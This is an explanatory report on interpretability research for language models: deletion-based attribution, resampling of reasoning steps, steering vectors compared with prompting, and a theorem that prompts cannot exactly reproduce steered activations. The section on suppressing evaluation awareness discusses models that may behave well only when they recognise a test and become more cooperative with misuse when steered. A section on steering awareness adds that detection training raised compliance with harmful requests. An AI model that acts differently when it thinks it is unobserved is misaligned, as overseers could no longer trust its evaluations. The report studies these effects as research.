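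After training, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, while a separate linear fit needs at least 32 passes. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 2,000 answers. AT2 was about as accurate as separate fits that used many deletions. It was more accurate than gradients or average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

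Here the white-box method is the substitute, since AT2 uses attention weights to approximate the effects of deletion with less compute. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry acknowledge that attention weights do not account for interactions between tokens, so AT2 does not solve the problem of repeated information.

A large coefficient shows that a head's attention helps predict what deletion would do, but it doesn't show that the head carried information from the source to the answer. To test that, a researcher would have to change the head's output, for instance by activation patching.

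All deletion scores can support claims about which parts of the input an answer depended on, but not about which internal component made the connection. They can still rule out some mechanisms, such as answering "No" whenever the word "shut" appears. Butler and colleagues likewise say that their method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave the question of how the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability.

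Whether an answer depends on a sentence is also different from whether the sentence supports it. A sentence the model misread can score high even though it contradicts the answer, and a sentence stating a fact the model learned in training can score zero. Source sentences' scores for a later statement also depend on what the answer has already said. In ContextCite's example, an answer gives someone's birth year as 1990 and then their age as 34. The age may appear independent of the source because the model can calculate it from the year it has just written.

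### Deletion produces unusual text

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. In another of ContextCite's examples, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves later tokens to new positions. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) calls it a major challenge to separate these direct effects of deletion from the effect of the missing content.

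*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) objects more generally that a prompt with parts removed or masked may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score partly reflects how the model happens to treat unfamiliar input. In its example, a classifier is trained on the sentiment of single words. If a researcher replaces a word with a mask token that the classifier never saw in this training, the training doesn't determine what the output should be, yet the word's score is measured against that output. Training the classifier on masked inputs would make them familiar but would also produce a different model.

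The objection is probably weaker when a large language model's prompt is missing one sentence, since ordinary text contains many short and incomplete passages. It is stronger when the prompt is missing a random half of its sentences, as in ContextCite, or when it is missing single words.

Replacing the sentence instead of deleting it keeps the text natural, but changes the comparison. The values below are again invented:

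| What takes the place of "Today is Monday." | Log-odds | Change from 3.0 | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 2.9 | Monday against no date |
| "Today is sunny." | 0.3 | 2.7 | Monday against an irrelevant sentence |
| "Today is Tuesday." | −3.0 | 6.0 | Monday against Tuesday |
| "It is Monday today." | 2.8 | 0.2 | A change of wording alone |

Substituting an irrelevant sentence is the closest natural alternative to deletion, and the similar scores of 2.7 and 2.9 suggest that shortening the text caused little of the effect. Replacing Monday with Tuesday doubles the score because it removes evidence for "No" and adds evidence for "Yes". Neither figure is more correct, but a researcher has to report which comparison produced it.

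The paraphrase is useful as a control, but it can't replace deletion because it keeps the information whose effect the researcher wants to measure. If rewording the sentence changed the log-odds by 2, a deletion score of 2.9 would be weak evidence that the model relied on the date. Several paraphrases and several irrelevant sentences would give a better idea of the variation than one of each.

Letting another language model write the replacement is riskier. A model asked to fill the gap after "It stays shut on Mondays" might well write "Today is Monday", which would make the original sentence appear to have no effect. Blocking attention to the sentence, as AT2 does in training, preserves the positions of the other tokens, but it requires access to the model's internals and puts it in a state that normal use may never produce.

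### When the model returns only text

Without log-probabilities, comparing one reply per prompt can miss a large effect. In the first table, deleting "Today is Monday" lowers the log-odds of "No" from 3.0 to 0.1, but "No" remains the most likely answer. A customer who compares only the most likely replies would score the sentence zero. For short answers, counting the answers in 100 replies to each prompt is enough to detect a difference of this size. *llmSHAP* (2025) finds that repeated sampling makes Shapley scores more stable. Storing one reply per subset and reusing it saves queries, but makes the model look less random than it is.

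A model may never write the same summary twice, so *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar the new text is to the original instead of counting matches. Its framework, MExGen, offers several ways to do this. One compares a single vector for each text, and BERTScore compares vectors for individual tokens. Others use a second language model to estimate how likely the original text is given the new one, or whether one text implies the other. MExGen scores whole sentences first and then divides selected ones into phrases or words, which saves queries on long documents.

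Where log-probabilities were available, BERTScore came closest to reproducing the scores based on them. The log-probability scores were still the most dependable, and did well on every evaluation measure Monteiro Paes and colleagues used.

The table compares leave-one-out with two MExGen methods that delete several parts at once, and with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool. Each figure summarises how much the output changed as the highest-scoring parts were deleted, up to 20% of the tokens, so higher is better. Figures are comparable only within a row.

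| Model and task | Output used | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, XSUM summaries | Log-probabilities | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| DistilBart, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Log-probabilities | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD questions | Log-probabilities | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2, XSUM summaries | Text only | 18.4 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
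| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Text only | 28.3 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Leave-one-out was nearly as good as the other MExGen methods when log-probabilities were available, but clearly the worst with text alone. One likely reason is that removing a single phrase often barely changes the generated text, so there is little to measure. The other methods have trouble with repetition. L-SHAP, for example, deletes only neighbouring parts together, so it would miss two identical statements at opposite ends of a document.

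In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more thought that explanations of summaries were faithful when they were based on BERTScore than when they were based on log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that explanations may sometimes be just as good with access only to a model's text. The survey can't support this because, as they note in the paper's limitations, it measured how convincing the explanations looked. The models were also old and small by current standards, with 306 million to 20 billion parameters.

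### Resampling the steps of a model's reasoning

Deletion is less informative when the text in question is the model's own reasoning, because the model can write the deleted step again. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measure a step's importance by restarting the reasoning just before it. They generate 100 continuations without the step and 100 that begin with it, and compare the final answers. From the first group they keep only continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original. The score is

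importance(i) = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after sentence i)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

They applied this to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote for ten mathematics problems. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's expected accuracy fell over several sentences, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when it decided to convert the number to decimal instead.

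An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion. More generally, this method gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave them to plans and to sentences where the model reconsidered. If a calculation is necessary for the answer but follows almost inevitably from an earlier plan, resampling scores the plan higher.

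Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two white-box measures. The first is how much attention a sentence receives from the attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. It had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling. The second measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how the predictions for each later sentence change. Its correlation with resampling was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

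They consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the two measures capture different effects. Resampling includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects. The correlation for blocked attention was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. But a correlation of 0.2 is too weak for either measure to replace the other on a particular sentence. Scoring each half of the 100 continuations separately would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

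Resampling can also give a low score to a sentence the model used, if the model would have reached the same insight later through different reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues list this among the problems their analysis does not fully address.

The method needs no activations, but it needs an interface that shows the full reasoning and lets the researcher restart it from any point. It also takes a lot of compute. A typical solution had 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating about 14,000 continuations and some 30 million tokens.

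## Can a prompt produce the behaviour that steering produces?

A user of a closed model can't add a steering vector to its activations, but can ask for the same behaviour in words, for example by writing "Mention the sea in every answer". Researchers can try both methods on open models, and prompting usually works better. Steering works about as well, or better, for some personality traits and some behaviours that developers train models to avoid.

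### From contrasting texts to a vector

In its simplest form, a steering vector is the difference between a model's average activation h, at one layer, on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't:

v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

Averaging cancels much of what the two sets share, such as their topics. While the model generates an answer, the researcher replaces h with h + αv. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, larger values steer it more strongly, and negative values steer it in the opposite direction.

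Researchers usually choose the steering strength α by trial and error. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this search takes hundreds of sampled answers for each vector, because a strength that suits one vector may not suit another. The paper's method avoids the search by learning the strength and direction together.

The matching prompt baseline is an instruction placed before the user's question. It needs no search for the steering strength α, but its effect depends on the wording. For this reason, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to adapt models, rates prompting as mixed on reliability. The comparison is also inexact, because the steering vector typically summarises dozens of examples while the prompt may contain only a description.

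### Prompts against vectors on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma's ordinary answers to other questions supplied 72 examples without it. Because different models wrote the two sets, part of the difference between their averages may reflect GPT-4o-mini's style and not the concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the baseline prompt, and was instructed to make Gemma include the concept even where it seemed out of place.

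Each method then answered ten everyday instructions per concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini acted as judge and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

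which is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained by gradient descent | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
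| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every steering method in all four columns. Its score varies across the columns, even though a prompt doesn't act on a particular layer, because each layer had its own list of concepts.

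The averages are easier to interpret as success rates. An overall score is either zero or between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.239 means that between 12% and 24% of the answers steered by difference in means scored above zero on every criterion. For prompts, the share was between 45% and 89%.

The vectors were related to the concepts despite their poor steering scores. Difference in means detected text containing the concept with an AUROC of 0.942 and the linear probe with 0.940, slightly above the 0.929 of a language model asked to judge the text. Yet the probe's direction was one of the worst for steering, so a direction that separates two sets of texts doesn't necessarily make the model write more of either.

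Prompting scored much higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while the steering vectors improved little or got worse. Current closed models are far larger and better at following instructions, so prompting's advantage may be greater there, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### Better labels for sparse autoencoder features

AxBench may have underrated sparse autoencoders. It took its descriptions of their features from a public database, and language models had written most of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions often concern single tokens and miss broader ideas. If a feature responds to sport in general but is labelled "the word *ball*", steering with it will fail the test because the label is wrong.

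Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they measured how well its activity on a post predicted a tag such as "baseball". They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma-2 9B with each feature at 20 strengths.

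On several forums these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompts still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed on scores for the presence of the concept alone, so steering's remaining disadvantage is largely its effect on the rest of the answer. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so 0 overall. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

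The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than it looks because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, not the simpler Stack Exchange tags. Prompts scored higher on the tags, so LoRA might have too. The procedure also starts from the features and looks for concepts that fit them, so a user who starts with a concept may find that no feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the method. Their results make sparse autoencoders more competitive with other steering methods, but a customer who can only use prompts is still at little disadvantage.

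### Personality traits and public figures

Most of AxBench's concepts are topics to mention, whereas Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits and imitations of famous people. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. The prompt baseline began with "You are" and a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

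| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These scores measure only the trait. Over all the behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and about 88, so steering's 2.9-point lead on personality traits doesn't mean that its answers were better. Prompting might well have won in that category too under AxBench's scoring, which gives 0 to an irrelevant answer however strongly it shows the trait.

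Bas and Novak attribute the results in the table to a difference between dispositions and knowledge. A vector can make a model sound more anxious on any subject, but a convincing imitation of Marie Curie has to mention radium at the right moment. This explanation is plausible for public figures but less secure as a general rule, because in a separate experiment with varying strengths, persona archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table. Public figures did worst in both experiments.

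If missing knowledge is the cause, the prompt need not state that knowledge. "You are Marie Curie" gives only a name, and the biography is in the model's weights. Because the name stays in the prompt, the attention modules can use it at every later token, so the model can retrieve radium for a question about chemistry and Warsaw for one about childhood. The steering vector adds the same numbers in both cases. A direct test would be to apply the vector with a short biography in the prompt. If the score then rose well above what the biography achieved alone, the vector would be supplying Curie's manner while the text supplied the facts.

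Prompts can also contain facts that the weights lack. If the museum opens this Monday for a concert, one sentence in the prompt can tell the model. A vector made from passages about open buildings might push the answer towards "Yes", but it couldn't tell the model about the concert.

### Requests that a model can refuse

A prompt is a request, and the model's answer can question it, mention it or refuse it. This matters most for behaviours that training discourages. In the table above, steering and prompting have nearly equal average scores on misalignment, but the results vary widely by trait. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination (making things up), but did worse than prompting on psychopathy in Llama.

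One likely reason for the result on hallucination is that a model asked to invent facts may decline, or may warn the reader that it is inventing them. A steering vector gives the model no such instruction to react to, although a steered model can still refuse the user's question. Researchers who want to observe a behaviour that the model will not perform on request therefore have a reason to steer, even if prompts do better on average.

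### Turning a prompt up or down

A steering vector also has a continuous strength, while instructions change in steps. "Mention the sea in every sentence" is stronger than "Mention the sea once", but nobody can write an instruction exactly halfway between them. This finer control is useful only over a limited range. As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength α, expression of the trait typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate value and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

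With access to log-probabilities, a researcher can give a prompt a continuous strength as well. The technique is known as classifier-free guidance, a name that comes from image generation. Let P₁(t) be the probability of the next token t with the instruction, and P₀(t) its probability without the instruction, after the same question and the same answer so far. The researcher gives every token the score

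s(t) = log P₀(t) + γ · [log P₁(t) − log P₀(t)]

then exponentiates the scores, divides by their total and samples the next token from the result. A γ of 0 ignores the instruction, 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, and values above 1 exaggerate the instruction's effect.

Suppose the instruction "Look on the bright side" lowers the log-odds of "No" in the museum example from 3.0 to 1.0. With γ = 2, the log-odds become 3.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 3.0) = −1.0, so "Yes" is now the more likely answer.

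This calculation is itself a form of steering. Log-odds are a projection of the final vector z, so if z₁ and z₀ are the final vectors with and without the instruction, the mixed probabilities are exactly those that the model would give with the final vector

z₀ + γ(z₁ − z₀)

The method therefore calculates a new vector for every token and adds it after the final layer. A normal steering vector is fixed and added earlier, so later layers can transform its effect.

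Setting γ too high causes failures, as setting α too high does. The mixed probability is proportional to P₁(t)^γ / P₀(t)^(γ−1). For example, a sensible token might have a probability of 0.5 with or without the instruction, while the instruction raises an absurd token's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. At γ = 2, their relative weights are 0.5 and 0.01. At γ = 3, they are 0.5 and 10, making the absurd token 20 times as likely as the sensible one.

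The full method needs the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, both with and without the instruction. The researcher must also be able to choose a token and continue from it, which a prefill allows. An answer of 200 tokens takes 400 requests if each returns one step. If the interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, the researcher can't calculate s(t) for any token missing from either list. These tokens may be the most interesting, because a word that the instruction strongly promotes may be far too unlikely to appear in the list produced without the instruction.

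Noise also grows. If the log-odds with and without the instruction have independent errors of size δ, the mixture's error is √(γ² + (γ − 1)²) × δ, or 2.2δ at γ = 2. A customer who receives only text can estimate both log-odds for a one-word answer by counting replies, then mix them. The method isn't available for longer text from Claude, which returns no log-probabilities.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

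Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is hard to suppress with a prompt. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may pass every evaluation and then behave differently with customers. An evaluator can write "This is not a test", but the model may treat that sentence as evidence of a test. Steering might weaken the recognition without adding text to the prompt.

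*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, using sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations and vectors from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional or real. The steered model said less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it gave misaligned responses more often.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was similar. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests. Inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern for that model, with little effect on deception, power-seeking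 or self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview had lower misalignment rates than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had without it.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the steered model behaves more as it would with real users, so ordinary tests underestimate its willingness to help with misuse. The other is that the model recognises misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. In that case it would also ask this outside tests, and the steering disabled a safeguard that real users would encounter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to give the unsteered model harmful requests taken from real use, in conversations where its evaluation representations stay weak. If it still refused them, the first explanation would be much weaker.

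A third possibility is that steering made the model worse in general, as it did in the experiments on open models. The limited effects on deception and power-seeking are evidence against this, but steering with vectors of the same size that are unrelated to testing would be a better control. According to thezvi, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 said it was being tested but mostly had little impact on awareness it did not express, so some of the good behaviour that remained may still have depended on recognising the test.

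None of this shows that a prompt would have failed. Anthropic's vectors are made from short contrasting statements, so a researcher could run the same audit with "The following is a real scenario" in the prompt, with a vector made from that contrast, and with neither. It is hard to decide which version comes closest to real use. Hua and his collaborators have trained models to act differently in evaluations. When training has fixed how a model behaves outside tests, researchers can check whether the prompt or the vector produces that behaviour.

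### Models can learn to detect steering

Steering has an advantage in such tests only if the model doesn't notice it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) asked seven open models whether someone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, which concept it represented. Without special training, the models reported at most 8.1% of the vectors. The paper then fine-tuned them on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, and no model reported a vector when there wasn't one.

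Detection depended on the steering vector's strength and direction. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no vectors below a strength of 1, but more than 90% at a strength of 2. It detected vectors made by other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training, but hardly any that pointed in other directions. A model trained this way could therefore fail to detect an unfamiliar kind of steering.

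Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones still gave fluent wrong answers. The training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% when it was not being steered.

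## Does a prompt put the model in the same internal state as steering?

A prompt and a steering vector can produce the same answer through different activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. "Non-surjective" means that some activations can't be produced by any prompt. The argument is largely convincing, but it reveals less about steering than the paper claims, because it also implies that a prompt never produces exactly the same activations as its paraphrases.

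### Why no prompt matches exactly

Let r be the activation at one layer and token position of a prompt, and v a steering vector. Steering changes r to r + v. A second prompt, with activation r′, matches the steered activation only if

v = r′ − r

The first premise is that prompts are countable. Each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one numbered list could contain them all. The differences r′ − r are therefore countable too, but the possible values of v form a continuum. If a researcher draws v at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals any of these differences is zero.

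Researchers calculate real steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random, so a match could arise by construction. If the only contrasting texts were the Tuesday and Monday versions of the museum prompt, v would equal r′ − r, and adding it to the Monday activation would give the Tuesday activation. The proof for difference-of-means vectors therefore requires at least two texts on each side, and has to show that averaging over them doesn't produce a match by coincidence.

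This step needs a second premise, which is that activations are real-analytic functions of the model's weights. Near any setting of the weights, in other words, a Taylor series gives their exact values. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for transformers whose MLPs use smooth functions such as GELU. A difference-of-means vector is a combination of activations, so it is real-analytic as well. For any two prompts, so is the squared distance

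g(weights) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

The activations match where g is zero. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the weights, however unrealistic, at which g is not zero. To construct one, they set most weights to zero, so that the model does little more than pass on token and position vectors, and they choose those vectors so that they can't cancel out.

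The final premise is that training starts from random weights. If developers draw these weights from a continuous distribution, the probability that g equals zero is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues use this argument to show that two different prompts almost surely never give the same activation, and that a finite number of training steps preserves this property. Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to steering. For each prompt, the probability that its activation matches the steered one is zero, and because there are countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

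The proof assumes that, on each side of the contrast, no position has the same token in every text. This is too strict, because prompts to chat models usually open with the same marker. A different choice of example weights would probably repair the proof, since a shared marker is no reason to expect the average difference to equal r′ − r.

A researcher could also choose v so that one steered activation matches the activation from another prompt. The match would almost surely end at the next token, because steering adds the same vector at every position, and v would also have to equal the difference between the two prompts' activations at that next position.

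### Paraphrases fail the same test

Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that changing "It stays shut on Mondays" to "It remains shut on Mondays" almost surely changes the activation at the end of the prompt. If being in the same internal state requires exactly equal activations, the two versions put the model in different states, but few people would conclude that it answers them by different mechanisms. Steering doesn't exactly reproduce a prompt's activations either, but since an ordinary rewording also fails to, this doesn't show that steering is unnatural.

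The theorem also doesn't limit how close a prompt can come to the steered state. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a ratio of two whole numbers, yet there is such a ratio within a billionth of it. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so there must be gaps between their activations, but the proof doesn't show how large they are. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

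They also acknowledge that the theorem does not cover quantised models, which store numbers in fewer bits. But even without quantisation, any model running on a computer rounds its activations. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, so there are 2 to the power of 32,768 possible activations. Each token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so there are more 2,000-token prompts than possible activations, and some of these prompts must produce exactly the same activation. The countability argument therefore fails for a single activation on real hardware. This doesn't mean that any of these prompts matches a steered activation, and matching one at many successive positions would be far harder.

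At one point, Mishra and colleagues go further and claim that no real prompt can produce the behaviour that steering produces. This doesn't follow from the theorem. Many different activations lead to the same words, so a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same activations.

### Searching for a matching prompt

The theorem doesn't rule out near matches, so the paper's experiments are more informative about them. Mishra and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one steering vector that reduced refusals and another that gave the model a malicious persona, and tested each on 10 prompts.

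The first test used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

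That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The search could therefore compare the steered activation with only one candidate per token in the vocabulary. It did not include prompts with other text before the question.

Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt word for word, and the model gave its unsteered answer. The nearest tokens stayed close to the original even when the steering was strong. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can imitate. Another interpretation is that distance is a poor guide to behaviour, because steering moved the activations less than most changes of wording would have but completely changed the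 answer.

The second experiment allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 demonstrations of the steered behaviour before the question and measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distance was smallest with no demonstrations and grew as they added more. Yet with 32 or 64 demonstrations, the model behaved more like its steered version. In the other models, and in a 4-bit version of Llama, the distance rose only slightly.

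They infer that demonstrations and steering work by different means. This may be true, but the distances don't establish it. Let the steering vector be (1, 0), and suppose that the demonstrations shift the activation by (1, 2). This shift contains the whole steering vector, yet it doubles the distance to the steered activation from 1 to 2 because it also moves the activation in another direction. That extra movement might reflect only the demonstrations' topic or length. It would help to report how much of the shift lies along the steering vector, and to repeat the test with 64 unrelated examples.

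Other searches also failed. An automatic prompt optimiser typically produced instructions to repeat part of the steered answer. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama-3.2-1B to copy a steered answer from its prompt, it did so word for word, but the activations at those words differed from the steered ones. The mechanisms very probably differed too, since copying an answer is a different task from composing one.

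They also optimised up to 15 artificial input vectors that didn't have to correspond to real tokens, but even these didn't reproduce the steered answers. The theorem doesn't apply to such inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes language models as invertible only when their inputs are restricted.

### Does steering create unusual states?

Research on the geometry of activations gives better reasons to think steering can create unusual states. Natural activations may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, that occupies only a small part of activation space. If the activations for the days of the week lay around a circle, for example, steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday would pass through the circle's interior, away from the activations for any day.

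*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering in a straight line moved the model's activations far from the manifold, a surface fitted to its natural activations. Steering along the manifold produced outputs more like those of an unsteered model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from the manifold, and that later layers then process them less reliably. This would explain why strong steering makes answers incoherent.

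A steered activation might not stay unusual, however. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. On this account, steering works by moving the activation into a different basin. The steered state could then differ from every prompted state at one layer but resemble some of them a few layers later.

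### Examples and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that examples in a prompt and steering vectors both change the model's belief in a concept, such as a persona, although they act at different points. "Belief" means a probability that the researchers infer from the model's answers.

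By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept equal its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior:

log-odds = a·m + b + g·Nᵏ

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds with neither. The constants a, g and k are fitted to the data. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The term a·m follows from the assumption that the model represents the concept along a single direction, so that a step along it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt.

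Suppose a = 2, b = −4, g = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to bring the log-odds to zero, where the model is equally likely to answer in character or not. With m = 1, four examples are enough, and with m = −1 it takes 36. In general, this crossover is at

N* = (−(a·m + b)/g)^(1/k)

The equation predicts that the probability of an answer in character follows an S-shaped curve as Nᵏ increases, and another as m increases. Steering should also move the first curve left or right without changing its shape, so near the crossover a small change in m or N could reverse the model's usual answer.

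Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They combined up to 128 examples with 29 steering strengths and averaged the results for each combination over 100 random sets of examples. They fitted the four constants separately for each persona, then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit.

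| Model | Correlation between predicted and measured probabilities | Correlation between predicted and measured crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It fell to 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

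Some of this agreement is to be expected, because log-odds that rise in a straight line always give an S-shaped curve when converted to probabilities, and many of the measured probabilities were close to 1, where even a rough model fits well. The accurate crossovers are stronger evidence, and show that the effects of steering and examples approximately add up in log-odds within a moderate range. A researcher can therefore work out how many examples have the same effect as a given steering strength.

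The equation has limits. When the steering was too strong, the probability of an in-character answer went to 0.5, or chance, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. The equation also fits individual prompts less well than averages over many prompts.

Mishra and colleagues object that examples and steering can't be equivalent mechanisms, because steering reaches activations that no prompt produces. The theorem and the equation can both be correct, since the equation describes only the log-odds, and many internal states can give the same log-odds, as the three-dimensional example in the section on log-probabilities showed.

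Bigelow and colleagues also describe their finding as a common mechanism, but their data do not establish one, because any two influences that contribute separately to the same log-odds would fit the equation. One of their exploratory experiments suggests an internal difference. They calculated steering vectors from prompts with various numbers of examples, and a single example sharply changed the vector's direction. After they scaled the vectors to the same length, those calculated with examples had a weaker effect than the one calculated without any.

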